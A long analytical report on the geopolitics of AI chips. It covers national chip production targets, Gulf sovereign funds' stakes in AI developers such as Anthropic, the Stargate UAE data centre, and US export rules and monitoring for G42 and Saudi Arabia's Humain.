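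Japan is taking a bigger risk, because Rapidus was founded only in 2022 and started with 7.3 billion yen from eight companies, less than half a percent of what the state has since committed. It licensed a 2-nanometre process from IBM and made its first working transistors with it in July 2025. It has to compete with TSMC for customers, which GlobalFoundries failed to do successfully. Even if Rapidus succeeds, it will depend on IBM's technology and ASML's machines, and its chips will be subject to American export law. Japan would gain a second source for chips it now has to get from Taiwan, in a supply chain where it already provides much of the equipment and materials.

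Europe has set the largest target and made the least progress towards it. The European Chips Act of 2023 aims to raise €43 billion of public and private money and increase Europe's share of the world chip market to 20% by 2030. The European Court of Auditors reported in 2025 that the Commission's own forecast for 2030 was 11.7%. Intel was to build a leading-edge plant in Magdeburg with €9.9 billion of German aid, but cancelled it in July 2025. The Dresden factory will make chips for cars and industrial machines. European industry needs these chips, and the factory may be a better use of the money than another attempt at a leading-edge plant, but it won't help build AI data centres.

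### Production figures to watch by 2028

A chokepoint is broken when a supplier's refusal to sell would barely affect the buyer. For China, a reasonable test is whether it could keep its present share of world AI compute, about 10%, using only chips it makes entirely by itself. Epoch expects Nvidia to make nearly 100 million H100-equivalents in 2028. If Nvidia then accounts for 60% of world production, roughly its share of the existing stock, the world will make about 160 million, and China would need to make about 16 million to keep its share.

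Huawei's forecast output with Chinese memory is about 1 million. Epoch is confident that the gap with Nvidia will be more than twentyfold, so output above 5 million would mean that Chinese memory production had grown much faster than Epoch thinks possible. That would be the earliest clear sign that the memory chokepoint was failing. Large increases in chip counts, market shares within China or self-sufficiency rates for all chips together would not necessarily be evidence of such a failure.

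Transistor density in a single layer is a better measure of progress in lithography than the density of a whole chip, which stacking can raise without better machines. SMIC's next process should reach about 137 million transistors per square millimetre. If China used its own lithography machines to produce chips in volume at more than 220 million, it would match the TSMC process Nvidia uses in 2026 and show that it no longer needed ASML for chips of that generation.

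The American threshold is measured in finished chips. About 72% of AI compute goes to the United States, which at Nvidia's 2026 volumes means about 4 million chips a year. If American plants could make and package 2 million of them, a blockade of Taiwan would halve the US supply instead of nearly ending it. Making 2 million chips a year takes only about 9,000 wafers a month, so the packaging figures will matter more than the wafer figures. The memory would still have to come from South Korea or Micron.

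Rapidus could matter even at quite a small scale. If it made 5,000 good wafers a month for AI chip designers, at 20 chips a wafer, that would be 1.2 million chips a year. If it made fewer wafers, or sold most of them to government-backed Japanese customers, that would suggest Japan had paid for a factory without getting a competitive foundry. In Europe, none of the subsidised factories due by 2028 is designed to make frontier AI chips.

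## What Gulf funds get for their stakes in AI companies and data centres

China, Japan and the United States have spent most of their chip money on factories at home. Gulf governments have also put a good deal of money into foreign AI companies and data centres. This is much quicker than building factories, because a fund can buy into a developer within weeks and the developer already has chips. The fund's say over those chips depends on the rights that come with its shares.

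The largest of these investors is MGX, which the sovereign wealth fund Mubadala and the AI company G42 founded in Abu Dhabi in 2024. Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, the UAE's national security adviser and the president's brother, chairs both MGX and G42. By mid-2026 MGX had raised $49 billion for its first fund. The money came from Gulf sovereign funds, pension funds around the world and other large institutions, according to *MGX AI fund hits $50bn as Abu Dhabi courts outsiders* (Dina, 2026). So some of the money MGX invests belongs to foreign savers.

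The main holdings are:

| Investor | Holding | Known size |
|---|---|---|
| MGX (Abu Dhabi) | Anthropic | Paper gain of about $20 billion in November 2026 |
| MGX | OpenAI | Co-led a $122 billion round, own share undisclosed |
| MGX | xAI, now part of SpaceX | Joined a $20 billion round |
| MGX | Aligned Data Centers | Part of a group that paid about $40 billion |
| Humain (Saudi Arabia) | xAI, now part of SpaceX | $3 billion |
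| Qatar Investment Authority | Anthropic and xAI | Undisclosed |
| Kuwait's sovereign wealth fund | Helix Digital Infrastructure | Part of a $10 billion venture |

*From data centres to $20b Anthropic gain* (Varghese, 2026) describes most of the MGX deals, and *The Gulf states are betting big on AI* (Hancock, 2026) covers the Saudi deal. Qatar joined Anthropic's $13 billion round in 2025, as EnterpriseAM reports, and invested again in the $65 billion round of May 2026. MGX is still buying, and a partnership it belongs to was in exclusive talks for data centres in Australia, Japan and Malaysia worth up to $25 billion, according to *MGX looks for data center assets in the Asia Pacific* (Warner, 2026).

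### What a shareholder can do

An ordinary share carries a vote. In most companies a majority of the votes elects the directors, who can dismiss the chief executive. Large investors in private companies often negotiate further rights, such as a board seat, regular financial reports, or a veto over a sale of the company. These rights usually end when the company lists on a stock exchange. After that, the investor can still vote, sell its shares or refuse to buy more.

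None of these rights gives the funds direct control over the chips. A majority owner can change how a company uses its chips by replacing the managers, but a small shareholder can only ask the managers to change it.

Foreign investors in American companies also face the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), a group of government departments that the Treasury leads. CFIUS can review any deal that gives a foreigner control of an American business. Under a 2018 law, it can also review much smaller stakes in companies with critical technology, critical infrastructure or sensitive personal data, if the investor gets any of the following:

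1. access to technical information that isn't public;
2. a seat on the board, an observer's seat, or the right to nominate someone for either;
3. a part in decisions about the technology, infrastructure or data, other than by voting its shares.

The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS) can demand conditions, and the president can block a deal or order the investor to sell. Its rules probably cover frontier AI developers, if only because they hold personal data on so many users. So the rights that would give a Gulf fund some say over an AI company's work also bring the deal under CFIUS's authority. A fund that forgoes those rights can usually invest faster and with less risk of a refusal.

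A review by CFIUS, the US committee that screens foreign investment, can delay a company's plans even when the government approves the deal. G42 agreed to buy a stake in Cerebras, an American designer of AI chips, and the review took so long that Reuters expected Cerebras to postpone its stock market listing. CFIUS cleared the deal in March 2025. That May, the Treasury announced a fast track for investors it already knows, which the UAE had reportedly lobbied for. The fast track shortens the wait, but an investor who wants a board seat still needs a review.

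### MGX's share of Anthropic

Anthropic's listing on November 19, 2026 makes it possible to estimate what one of these stakes amounts to. MGX's spokesperson gave Bloomberg the size of its paper gain, about $20 billion at the day's closing price of $97.17. If MGX owns N shares and paid c dollars for each on average, then

N × (97.17 − c) = 20 billion

Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today’s IPO* that Amazon's 1.94 billion shares are 14.6% of Anthropic, which implies a total of about 13.3 billion shares.

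The value of c is unknown. At the IPO, $83 a share valued Anthropic at about $1.5 trillion. Scaling that price by valuation, with a small allowance for newly issued shares, gives about $22 a share for the February 2026 round, which valued the company at $380 billion, and about $55 for the May round, which valued it at $965 billion.

| Average price MGX paid | Shares | Part of Anthropic | Total cost |
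|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (lower limit) | 206 million | 1.5% | $0 |
| $22 | 266 million | 2.0% | $6 billion |
| $55 | 474 million | 3.6% | $26 billion |

The last row is very unlikely. Existing commitments from hyperscalers made up $15 billion of the $65 billion raised in May, so $26 billion would have been about half of everything else. Yet the announcement, as GIC published it, names MGX only among the "significant investors", below the firms that led the round. (GIC, a Singaporean state fund, was one of those firms.)

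MGX probably bought much of its stake before 2026. Bloomberg's *MGX Said to Near Investment in Anthropic’s $20 Billion Fundraise* (2026) reported that MGX was discussing only "hundreds of millions" for the February round. Even $1 billion at $22 a share would have gained just $3.4 billion by November. Varghese reports that MGX already had a stake before February, although EnterpriseAM knew of no earlier Middle Eastern backer except Qatar. Older, cheaper shares would lower MGX's average purchase price, so it probably owns about 2% of Anthropic or a little less.

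That is enough to make MGX one of the largest institutional investors in the company, leaving out the founders and strategic partners, according to 界面's *Anthropic创纪录IPO助阿布扎比AI投资机构MGX浮盈200亿美元* (2026). It carries very few votes. Anthropic has several classes of shares, which Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, sets out:

- Class A shares are the ordinary ones. Together they have 49.9% of the general vote, however many there are.
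- A single Class F share has the other 50.1%. A company belonging to the seven founders holds it.
- A single Class T share lets the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body of trustees, elect a majority of the board.
- Class N shares earn the same profits as Class A but generally have no vote. Amazon, Google and other business partners hold them.

MGX presumably has Class A shares, since it isn't a supplier. There are roughly 9 billion of those, so its stake would be up to 3% of the class and up to 1.5% of the general vote. According to Zinner (2026) in *Anthropic After the IPO*, that vote elects three of the seven directors, and the trust elects the other four. As long as the founders agree, they win every general vote. Lichtenberg reports that Anthropic's filing warns buyers of Class A shares that their votes will usually make no difference. If most of the founders can't agree, their votes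 are divided in the same proportions as the Class A votes, so MGX's stake could matter in a very close contest.

Amazon and Google together own 28% of Anthropic but have no general voting rights. They have a stronger hold on it as suppliers. Anthropic has promised to pay Google at least $121.3 billion by 2033 and Amazon at least $110 billion by 2036, whether or not it uses the capacity. Zinner points out that having such contracts doesn't show that a supplier has used them to put pressure on Anthropic. But a supplier could use them that way. MGX has no known contract of this kind.

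Anthropic's structure is unusual, so it doesn't represent every developer. MGX may have better rights at OpenAI, because it co-led a very large funding round and OpenAI is still private. Humain calls itself a "significant" minority shareholder in xAI, but its $3 billion investment has since become shares in SpaceX. In June 2026, SpaceX was about to list at a valuation of $1.77 trillion. Unless Humain's investment had grown to several times its original value by then, it owned well under 1% of SpaceX.

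MGX also owns parts of three competing companies, which EnterpriseAM considers a massive advantage. The stakes are a good hedge, because MGX profits whichever company does best. They probably don't help MGX learn much about the companies' technology, though, since each has a reason to keep secrets from a shareholder that also backs its rivals.

### Data centres bring more control

When a group of investors buys a whole data centre company, it can appoint the directors, decide where to build and choose the tenants. MGX shares this kind of control over Aligned with the other buyers, BlackRock's infrastructure arm and a partnership that BlackRock backs. The group agreed to buy Aligned in October 2025 and has since committed another $5 billion to expansion.

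A company like Aligned mainly leases out buildings with power and cooling. The tenants usually install their own chips and decide what to run on them. The owner has the most influence when a lease ends or a new site opens, because it can then choose among tenants who all need electricity quickly. American law applies to the American sites whoever owns them.

Kuwait has a similar position in Helix, which Semafor reports will build and finance data centres, power stations and fibre links for the hyperscalers. Kuwait's partners are the investment firm KKR, Nvidia and the power company Vistra, and a former head of Amazon's cloud business will run Helix. Kuwait should earn money from AI compute through Helix, but hyperscalers will use the data centres.

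The split between who pays for computing capacity and who uses it is even clearer at a planned French campus. MGX, the French state bank Bpifrance and the French developer Mistral intend to build up to 3 gigawatts of capacity there, and Mistral will have priority access. If MGX asked for some of that access for itself or for an Emirati developer, the request has not become public.

### How far the builders depend on Gulf money

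A shareholder with hardly any votes can still influence a company that badly needs more money from it. Anthropic seems to have been in that position in 2025, when the prospect of Gulf money led Amodei to drop his objections to accepting it.

The funds don't publish most of their investments, so any estimate of their share of the money raised is rough. OpenAI's $122 billion round, xAI's $20 billion round and Anthropic's three big fundraisings of 2026 ($30 billion, $65 billion and about $107 billion with the IPO) add up to $344 billion. MGX and Humain would have supplied 15% of that if MGX had put its entire $49 billion fund into these deals, but the fund had invested in 14 companies by the time it closed. If between a third and a half of the fund went to the three developers, the two investors supplied 6% to 8%. Qatar's money and anything MGX invested from outside the fund would raise that,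 so roughly 5% to 10% seems a fair guess.

Gulf funds' share of all AI spending is smaller, because the hyperscalers pay for most of their data centres from their own income and borrowing. MGX's whole fund would cover about four weeks of the $650 billion the four biggest spenders planned to invest in 2026.

Builders could probably replace most of this money at a somewhat higher cost:

- Investors ordered nearly seven times the shares on offer in Anthropic's IPO, according to a Bloomberg report in Gulf News. Investors often order more than they want when they expect to get only part of it. But even if real demand was a third of the orders, it was more than double the supply.
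- Nvidia disclosed $99 billion of equity investments in August 2026, as The Information reported. That is twice the size of MGX's fund.
- Google committed up to $40 billion to Anthropic in April 2026, according to Fortune (2026).
- Private funds write large cheques too. The American investment firm Coatue had a stake of $10.5 billion shortly before the IPO, by the figure in Hedgeweek's *Coatue poised for multibillion-dollar gain from $10.5bn Anthropic stake* (2026).

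Gulf funds had more leverage in 2025 than at the end of 2026. A $1 billion investment would have been nearly 8% of Anthropic's $13 billion round in 2025, but less than 1% of what the company raised in November 2026.

Gulf funds could regain their leverage in a slump. Abu Dhabi got the factories that became GlobalFoundries because AMD was short of money in 2008. Anthropic has promised to spend roughly $900 billion over the coming years, nearly all of it on compute and infrastructure, and $70.7 billion falls due in the year after September 2026. If share prices collapsed and private investors withdrew, a state fund that could wait ten years for a return would be in a strong position to ask for board seats or reserved compute, though CFIUS could refuse some of those terms.

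Dependence might also affect what a company is willing to say. Biddle (2026), in *Anthropic Says We Must Stop Authoritarian AI*, criticises Anthropic for a May 2026 policy paper that urged democracies to stay ahead of authoritarian governments in AI. The paper concentrated on China and didn't mention that Abu Dhabi, an authoritarian monarchy, owned part of the company. Anthropic may have left this out to avoid offending its investors, or only because the paper was about China. Biddle offers no evidence that MGX asked for anything.

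### The stake in World Liberty Financial

The most disputed Emirati purchase was a stake in World Liberty Financial, a cryptocurrency company that has no AI chips. President Trump and his sons launched it in 2024 with Steve Witkoff, who became Trump's envoy to the Middle East, and Witkoff's sons. Four days before Trump's inauguration in January 2025, a company linked to Sheikh Tahnoon agreed to buy 49% of it for $500 million. The Wall Street Journal revealed the deal a year later. The Trump family's companies reportedly received at least $187 million up front, and the Witkoff family at least $31 million.

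*American National Security for Sale*, a report by the Senate Banking Committee's Democratic minority, argues that the purchase may have bought influence over American policy. G42's chief executive, Peng Xiao, and its general counsel joined World Liberty's board. In May 2025 World Liberty announced that MGX would use USD1, World Liberty's stablecoin (a digital token meant to stay worth one dollar), to pay for a $2 billion investment in the crypto exchange Binance. A stablecoin's issuer earns interest on the dollars backing it. At 4%, that would be $80 million a year, of which about $30 million would go to the Trump family.

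The report then lists ten decisions since March 2025 that helped the UAE or its business partners. They include chip export permissions, the clearance of G42's stake in Cerebras, the fast track for known investors, an arms sale, a pardon for Binance's founder, and MGX's 15% stake in the new American TikTok company. The report says these decisions "raise the possibility" of a pay-to-play scheme.

The White House has denied any conflict of interest, and World Liberty has said the deal had nothing to do with chip policy. In February 2026 Trump told reporters that he hadn't known about the investment and that his sons handled the business. No court or regulator has found misconduct, and a report by one party's senators is not a committee finding.

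The order of events fits the accusation, as does the price, if Forbes was right that the deal made no financial sense for the Emiratis. But several of the decisions have other plausible explanations. Nvidia and other companies had lobbied against the AI Diffusion Rule, and its withdrawal helped dozens of countries. Saudi Arabia's Humain got permission for as many chips as G42 on the same day in November 2025, though no Saudi stake in World Liberty is known. This comparison is imperfect, because the Trump family also licenses its name to property projects in Saudi Arabia. And in July 2026 the UAE, but not Saudi Arabia, got an exemption from most chip licensing. Internal records of how officials made these decisions would be much better evidence than the timing.

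If the purchase did buy influence, it was over the government that licenses the chips. That matters more to Abu Dhabi's plans than 1.5% of the vote at Anthropic, but it would be less secure than a shareholding, because a later administration could reverse its predecessor's decisions and investigate how officials made them.

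## Who controls the AI data centres built in the Gulf

MGX is too small a shareholder to tell Anthropic what to do with its chips. The Emirati state ought to have more control over a data centre in Abu Dhabi, because an Emirati company builds it on Emirati land and local power stations supply its electricity.

The main case is Stargate UAE, a 1-gigawatt data centre that G42 is building for OpenAI, with Oracle, Nvidia, Cisco and SoftBank as partners. It is the first part of a 5-gigawatt campus that the US and UAE presidents unveiled on May 15, 2025. G42 has very close ties to the state because Sheikh Tahnoon, the UAE's national security adviser, controls it, according to The Straits Times' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026).

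### What G42 has built

Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate UAE* estimates that nothing was running at the site yet in mid-November 2026. On December 8, G42's data centre company, Khazna, announced that it had finished the two buildings for the first 200 megawatts. Telecompaper's *G42 reaches key construction milestones at UAE-US AI campus* reports that the buildings are now in commissioning, the testing done before normal use.

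That is close to the original schedule of 200 megawatts by the end of 2026, but later than G42 hoped a year ago, when *Stargate UAE's first phase to be completed in third quarter of 2026* (Kamel, 2025) described work as going at full speed. Epoch expects the full gigawatt in early 2028, but its latest detailed satellite image, from November 2025, shows no clear sign of further buildings. Khazna says it is only now mobilising for the next phase.

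The other 4 gigawatts are still only planned, and the plan has probably changed from the one the presidents unveiled. Since the Iranian attacks, officials have been considering several sites across the country instead of a single campus. G42 says the project is progressing as planned.

The number of chips needed depends on what a megawatt includes. Just Security estimates that the 35,000 GB300 chips in G42's November 2025 licence would fill a 100-megawatt data centre, or 350 chips per megawatt. The research firm TrendForce based its estimate on the power each rack draws. A rack of 72 GB300 chips draws about 140 kilowatts, so a megawatt can power 1,000/140 × 72, or about 514 chips. The Times of Israel's *Stargate UAE AI datacenter to begin operation in 2026* reports TrendForce's estimate of roughly 100,000 chips for the first 200 megawatts.

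| Capacity | Chips at 350 per megawatt | Chips at 514 per megawatt |
|---|---|---|
| 100 megawatts | 35,000 | 51,000 |
| 200 megawatts (built) | 70,000 | 103,000 |
| 1 gigawatt (Stargate UAE) | 350,000 | 514,000 |
| 5 gigawatts (whole plan) | 1.75 million | 2.57 million |

The two estimates differ by a factor of about 1.5, roughly the ratio of a data centre's total electricity use to the amount its computers use. The difference therefore probably comes from whether cooling is counted, rather than from different assumptions about the chips. Epoch counts only the computers' power at Stargate UAE, and estimates that the first 200 megawatts will hold 253,000 H100-equivalents. That is about 101,000 GB300s, at two and a half H100s each, so the higher figures look like the better guide. On that basis, the licence for 35,000 chips covered about a third of the chips needed to fill the two buildings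 that now stand there.

Epoch projects that Stargate UAE will have about 2 million H100-equivalents at its full gigawatt. That is eight times the compute of the first 200 megawatts for five times the power, because Epoch expects newer chips in the later buildings. If the world's stock of AI compute keeps growing 2.5-fold a year, Stargate UAE would have about 2% of it in early 2028.

### Owner, operator and tenant

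G42 pays for the buildings, and Epoch thinks it probably owns the chips as well. Reuters puts the cost of the whole gigawatt at $30 billion, while Epoch estimates about $38 billion. G42 carries much of the financial risk, and in return it should collect the rent.

G42 said in May 2025 that OpenAI and Oracle would operate the Stargate UAE data centre, according to IEEE ComSoc's *OpenAI partners with G42 to build giant data center for Stargate UAE* (2025). UAE Embassy's *UAE, US Presidents attend unveiling of Phase 1* quotes the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, as saying that American companies would operate the data centres across the whole campus and offer American-managed cloud services from them. The official announcement referred more vaguely to operation "in partnership with several US companies", which leaves room for Emirati staff. If Lutnick's version is right, American companies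 control access to chips that G42 probably owns.

OpenAI is also the main user. If it has a long lease, it decides what the chips compute for most of their useful life, much as Anthropic does with the Google chips it leases. G42 couldn't replace OpenAI with any tenant it liked, because the two governments reserved the campus's computing for American hyperscalers and approved cloud providers under the 2025 partnership, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025). The governments also agreed to work together on stricter checks of customers' identities.

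Emirati ministries and companies will therefore get much of their benefit as customers. Oracle's chairman, Larry Ellison, expects the finished site to have the capacity to connect every government agency and commercial institution in the country to the world's most advanced models. That access could be worth a great deal to the UAE, and the agencies don't need to control any chips to get it. But an American developer decides which models they can use, at least on OpenAI's part of the campus.

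The UAE and the United States both have legal authority over the site. The UAE has it because the buildings are on its territory. The United States has it because OpenAI and Oracle are American companies and because its export law still applies to the chips after delivery. If G42 wanted to transfer some of the chips to another Emirati company, the transfer could need American permission even if the chips stayed in the UAE.

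The remaining kind of control is over the supply of new chips, and here G42 has spent three years negotiating.

### From the Microsoft deal to the first delivery

American exporters have needed a licence to ship advanced chips to parts of the Middle East since October 2023, as ThePrint notes. G42 was a difficult case because of its history with Chinese suppliers, and Microsoft helped it move away from them.

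In April 2024 Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42 and took a seat on its board. By then G42 had removed its Huawei equipment, and it moved work onto Microsoft's cloud. Microsoft also got the right to audit how G42 used its technology, under an agreement that involved the US and UAE governments, according to TNW's *G42 gave up Huawei, then let Washington watch its data centres*. As far as outsiders know, MGX has no comparable rights at Anthropic, where its stake is worth more than ten times what Microsoft invested in G42. This is presumably because G42 needed Microsoft's technology and its standing in Washington, while Anthropic could have found the money elsewhere.

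Washington approved some Nvidia chips for G42 the same year, including a sizeable order of H100s, as Semafor's *How the UAE got the US to bless its AI ambitions* reported. Much larger quantities were under discussion in May 2025, when the two governments announced a partnership that allowed the UAE up to 500,000 of Nvidia's best chips a year. G42 would get a fifth of them and American companies the rest, according to SemiAnalysis' *AI Arrives in the Middle East*. In return, the UAE agreed to cut its AI ties with China and invest in American data centres.

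G42's share would have been 100,000 chips a year, enough for about 195 megawatts at 514 chips per megawatt. At that rate, G42 would have needed about five years to equip Stargate UAE from its own share. The full 500,000 chips a year would have equipped the whole 5-gigawatt campus in the same time. Most of the campus would therefore have depended on chips imported by American companies.

The partnership was a statement of intent, and each shipment to G42 still needed a licence. G42's November 2025 licence for 35,000 chips and Humain's identical one were both conditional on "rigorous security and reporting requirements", according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports*. That was enough for G42 to start, but Semafor's *Abu Dhabi's G42 secures Nvidia chips but says needs far more* (2025) reported that neither company could carry out its plans with 35,000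 chips.

The chips took almost six more months to arrive. In May 2026 the UAE's ambassador in Washington, Yousef Al Otaiba, announced the first batch and said more were on the way (The National, *UAE receives first shipment of Nvidia's advanced AI chips*). A year after the partnership, despite a nominal quota of half a million chips a year, the public evidence was one delivery of unknown size to G42.

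### The rule of July 10, 2026

BIS, the Commerce Department's export control office, then eased export controls for the UAE. Its *Department of Commerce Eases Export Controls for UAE* (2026) attributes the change to the UAE's status as a major defence partner and its support in the war with Iran. The UAE also reaffirmed its promise to match its spending at home with investment in American AI infrastructure.

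In *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates*, published in the Federal Register, BIS moved the UAE out of two restrictive country groups and into Group A:5, which contains close American allies. As BIS was enforcing its rules at the time, countries in that group could generally import AI chips without a licence. For the UAE, however, BIS kept the licence requirement and added an exception for exports where the final recipient of the chips and every end user are on a list of approved parties.

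| Party in the UAE | Can it get AI chips without a licence? | Until when? |
|---|---|---|
| Government agencies, including the armed forces | Yes | No end date |
| Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI, with their subsidiaries | Yes | No end date |
| G42 and its cloud company Core42 | Yes | April 6, 2027 |
| MGX | No, but BIS intends to review its applications favourably | |
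| Everybody else | No | |

The approval for government agencies doesn't cover state-owned companies or the government's contractors. An Emirati state airline that wanted its own AI cluster would have to apply for a licence or ask BIS to add it to the list. The commerce secretary decides such requests within 30 days, after consulting the secretary of state and the president's national security adviser.

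BIS kept the licence requirement for the most powerful chips by relying on the worldwide requirement in the AI Diffusion Rule, even though that rule is not enforced. Covington's *U.S. Department of Commerce Grants the UAE Additional License Exception Eligibility* (2026) explains that for weaker AI chips, BIS had to name the UAE in the rules.

The approval for G42 and Core42 is set to end on April 6, 270 days after the rule took effect. BIS says the two companies must "become U.S. companies" by then or apply for a new approval. But the note in the regulation is stricter, because the approval expires automatically on that date unless BIS gives notice otherwise. Read literally, this means that even if G42 had become a U.S. company, it would still have reason to get written notice from BIS.

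### Whether G42 has near-unfettered access

An article in Just Security concluded that the BIS rule on exports to the UAE offers the Emirati government and G42 "near-unfettered access" to the most advanced American AI technology. Law firms that analysed the rule were mostly more cautious. *BIS Liberalizes Export Licensing Rules for Shipments to the UAE* (Egan, Leiter and colleagues, 2026) calls it a "meaningful liberalization" with some limitations. *BIS Upgrades UAE Export Control Status* (Morgan Lewis, 2026) finds no general easing for AI chips. *US Extends EAR Enhanced Favourable Treatment to the UAE* (National Law Review, 2026) argues that press reports often got this wrong, because BIS widened the exceptions for recipients it approves by name but left the licensing requirements in place.

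The lawyers are right about the UAE as a country, but Just Security's description is fairly accurate for G42 itself until April 2027. Unlike the November 2025 licence, the rule doesn't cap the number of chips, and it doesn't repeat that licence's security conditions.

Nine months may be too short for G42 to make much use of the permission. It can order chips, but Nvidia decides when to deliver them, and chips are of little use without buildings. The first two buildings at Stargate UAE took about a year and a half, and a company can't responsibly plan 5 gigawatts of capacity on a permission that expires before the next building is ready.

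The April 2027 deadline threatens G42's place as an owner of compute much more than it threatens the Stargate UAE data centre. OpenAI and Oracle are both on the list with no end date, so after the deadline either of them could apparently import chips for the site without a licence, as long as every end user was also on the list. G42 would then own the buildings and whatever chips it already had, while its American partners would own the new ones.

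The rule also matters for Chinese access. Approval doesn't override the separate restrictions in part 744 of the export regulations. According to Covington, an exporter still needs a licence if the recipient has its headquarters or ultimate parent in China. The exporter also needs one if it has reason to know that the chips will train a model for a Chinese company and that the model is for weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence.

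If a Chinese retailer rents chips in Abu Dhabi to train a shopping assistant, neither restriction seems to apply, because the retailer never receives the hardware and the model has no military use. Just Security is therefore right that the July rule gave up a real safeguard, since the earlier licences had limited remote access by Chinese customers. BIS's November rule on remote access suggests that it too thought the existing restrictions left a gap.

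BIS could also remove a company from the list without advance notice or public comment. Export control law allows this, and BIS issued the July rule the same way. The American companies face the same risk, but they are likely to have more political allies in Washington than G42 does.

The new status could also affect the Gulf funds' investments in the United States. Some foreign investors in companies with sensitive technology have to notify CFIUS, the committee that screens such deals. Morgan Lewis thinks the Emirati government could be spared some of those filings because it can now receive many sensitive goods under a licence exception. G42 and Core42 don't have that exception, so the new status wouldn't spare them any filings.

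### The talks on selling G42

G42 has been looking for American owners since the rule came out. In July, Al Bayan's *«وول ستريت جورنال»: «جي 42» تبحث بيع أسهم إلى مستثمرين أمريكيين* (2026) relayed a Wall Street Journal report that the company was considering selling some shares to American investors. By September, according to a Bloomberg report that TNW summarises, executives had held exploratory talks with American companies about a majority stake. Another option was to set up a new company in the United States. They had made no final decision, and G42 declined to comment.

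Morgan Lewis points out that BIS hasn't defined what it means to become a US company. The possible meanings differ a great deal in what the UAE would give up:

- G42 could move its legal seat to the United States and keep the same shareholders. The American government would get a stronger legal hold on the company, but Sheikh Tahnoon would still run it.
- American investors could buy most of the shares while the present owners kept most of the votes, as Anthropic's founders have done. The profits would go to the Americans and the decisions would stay in Abu Dhabi.
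- American investors could buy most of the votes. They would then choose the managers of the company that owns the buildings and probably the chips.

Under the reported Emirati promise of majority American ownership, changing a company's legal address would not be enough, but the promise doesn't settle who would hold the voting rights. G42's shareholders already include Microsoft and the American investment firm Silver Lake, alongside Abu Dhabi's Mubadala, and evidently those American stakes did not satisfy BIS.

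If the Americans got a majority of the votes, the UAE would have paid for a national AI company and then sold control of it to keep it supplied with chips. The country would get money for the shares and still have the data centres on its territory. It might consider that a good bargain, since its stated goals are largely economic.

TNW argues that American ownership is attractive because it is the only structure that doesn't need renewing. That seems too strong. If BIS treated an American-owned G42 like Amazon or Oracle, the company's permission would have no expiry date, but it would still depend on BIS's discretion.

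### What Washington could see inside the data centres

G42 has also tried to reassure Washington by making its data centres easier to monitor. It has two systems for this, but only one is known to be working.

The "regulated technology environment" is a set of security rules and equipment for running American chips. G42 says it screens staff, restricts who can enter the building or log in, records what they do, and keeps the regulated machines apart from its other systems. The controls draw on a standard catalogue that the US government publishes for its own computer systems. In April 2026 the State Department called the environment "already operational", according to Bloomberg Government's *US, UAE to ‘Deepen’ AI Export Controls Talks After Joint Meeting* (2026).

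The "common operating picture", the more unusual idea, would continuously show where G42's American chips are, who controls them and whether their use is authorised. G42 also wants to track the chips' use cryptographically, so that nobody could alter the records undetected. Jacob Helberg, an under secretary of state, told Congress in February 2026 that the system could give American policymakers "total transparency and assurance" that nobody was getting improper access.

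Two months later the State Department made a more modest claim, saying that G42 and its American partners were "exploring" the system. G42's announcement is mostly about what it intends to do. The company had already used the phrase "common operating picture" in November 2025, when it said that its licence built on one the two countries had developed (AAP's *G42 Receives U.S. Approval for Advanced AI Chip Exports*), but it may have meant only a shared understanding between officials.

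Even if everything works as G42 describes, each measure would answer some questions and leave others open:

| Measure | What it can show | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|
| Checking the location of chips | Whether someone has moved them to another site | Who is using them from a distance |
| Screening staff and logging access | Which people and accounts used the machines | Who is behind a customer that hides its real owner |
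| Tracking use | How much computing a customer did, and perhaps on which job | What the customer wants the result for |
| Keeping the machines apart | Whether data left by an unapproved route | What happens to a stolen model once it runs elsewhere |

Location checks would work well against ordinary smuggling but would do nothing about the Chinese retailer in the earlier example, who wants the chips to stay where they are. To detect such a customer, Washington depends on G42 or the American operator knowing who its customers are.

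The system would also be more useful if American officials could read the measurements directly, because G42 would then have to defeat the equipment to mislead them. If they only got reports from G42, they would have to trust the company they were trying to check. In its announcement, G42 promises "structured engagement channels" with regulators, which could mean either arrangement.

Monitoring of this kind would let the United States watch chips after they are sold, which it has mostly been unable to do. Monitoring alone wouldn't let it switch the machines off, but it could respond to what it saw by stopping the next delivery or asking OpenAI and Oracle to act.

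The July rule weakened the legal basis for these measures, because new chips now arrive without a licence that could carry security conditions. G42 still has a strong reason to continue them, because BIS considers an applicant's compliance record when deciding whom to approve, and G42 may have to apply before April. Morgan Lewis expects the measures to shape what the US government asks of other companies in the region.

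### Saudi Arabia's Humain

Humain is in a similar position to G42, but it has made less progress in getting permission and needs money more. Saudi Arabia's Public Investment Fund set up Humain in May 2025 and has provided most of its funding so far. The fund has about $900 billion but wants its companies to rely on it less (Hancock, 2026, *Saudi AI giant races to fund data center expansion*). Humain is therefore preparing to list its shares, which its chief executive, Tareq Amin, wants to do in Riyadh and New York by 2029. It was also looking for investors in a $2.5 billion data centre fund.

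Humain plans 1.9 gigawatts of AI computing by 2030 and more than 6 by 2034. All the data centres in Saudi Arabia had 467 megawatts of capacity in early 2026. At 514 chips per megawatt, the 2030 plan needs nearly a million chips of the GB300's size, and Humain's licence of November 2025 covered 35,000. Humain had earlier spoken of 600,000 chips over three years. It received some of its Blackwell chips soon after the licence, in December 2025, and Saudi government services have reportedly begun to use them.

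Saudi Arabia doesn't have the UAE's new status, and neither does any other Middle Eastern state, including Israel, according to Semafor's *UAE wins access to US AI chips and other advanced technology* (2026). Humain, a Saudi company, therefore still has to apply for licences, and Washington can attach conditions to each one. Mohammed Soliman, who argued for the Gulf licences, told Hancock that outside investors would pay for construction and help Humain prepare for an arrangement like G42's. If he is right, Humain may sell shares partly to qualify for chips.

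Humain's partners include xAI and Amazon's cloud business, so American companies are likely to be among its largest customers. These customers would become even more important if Humain listed its shares while still building its data centres. Kurt Davis, an adviser at the consultancy Alvarez & Marsal, points out that Humain would then be asking public investors for money before doing most of its spending. Those investors would want to see signed contracts, and only a few companies can use hundreds of megawatts of capacity.

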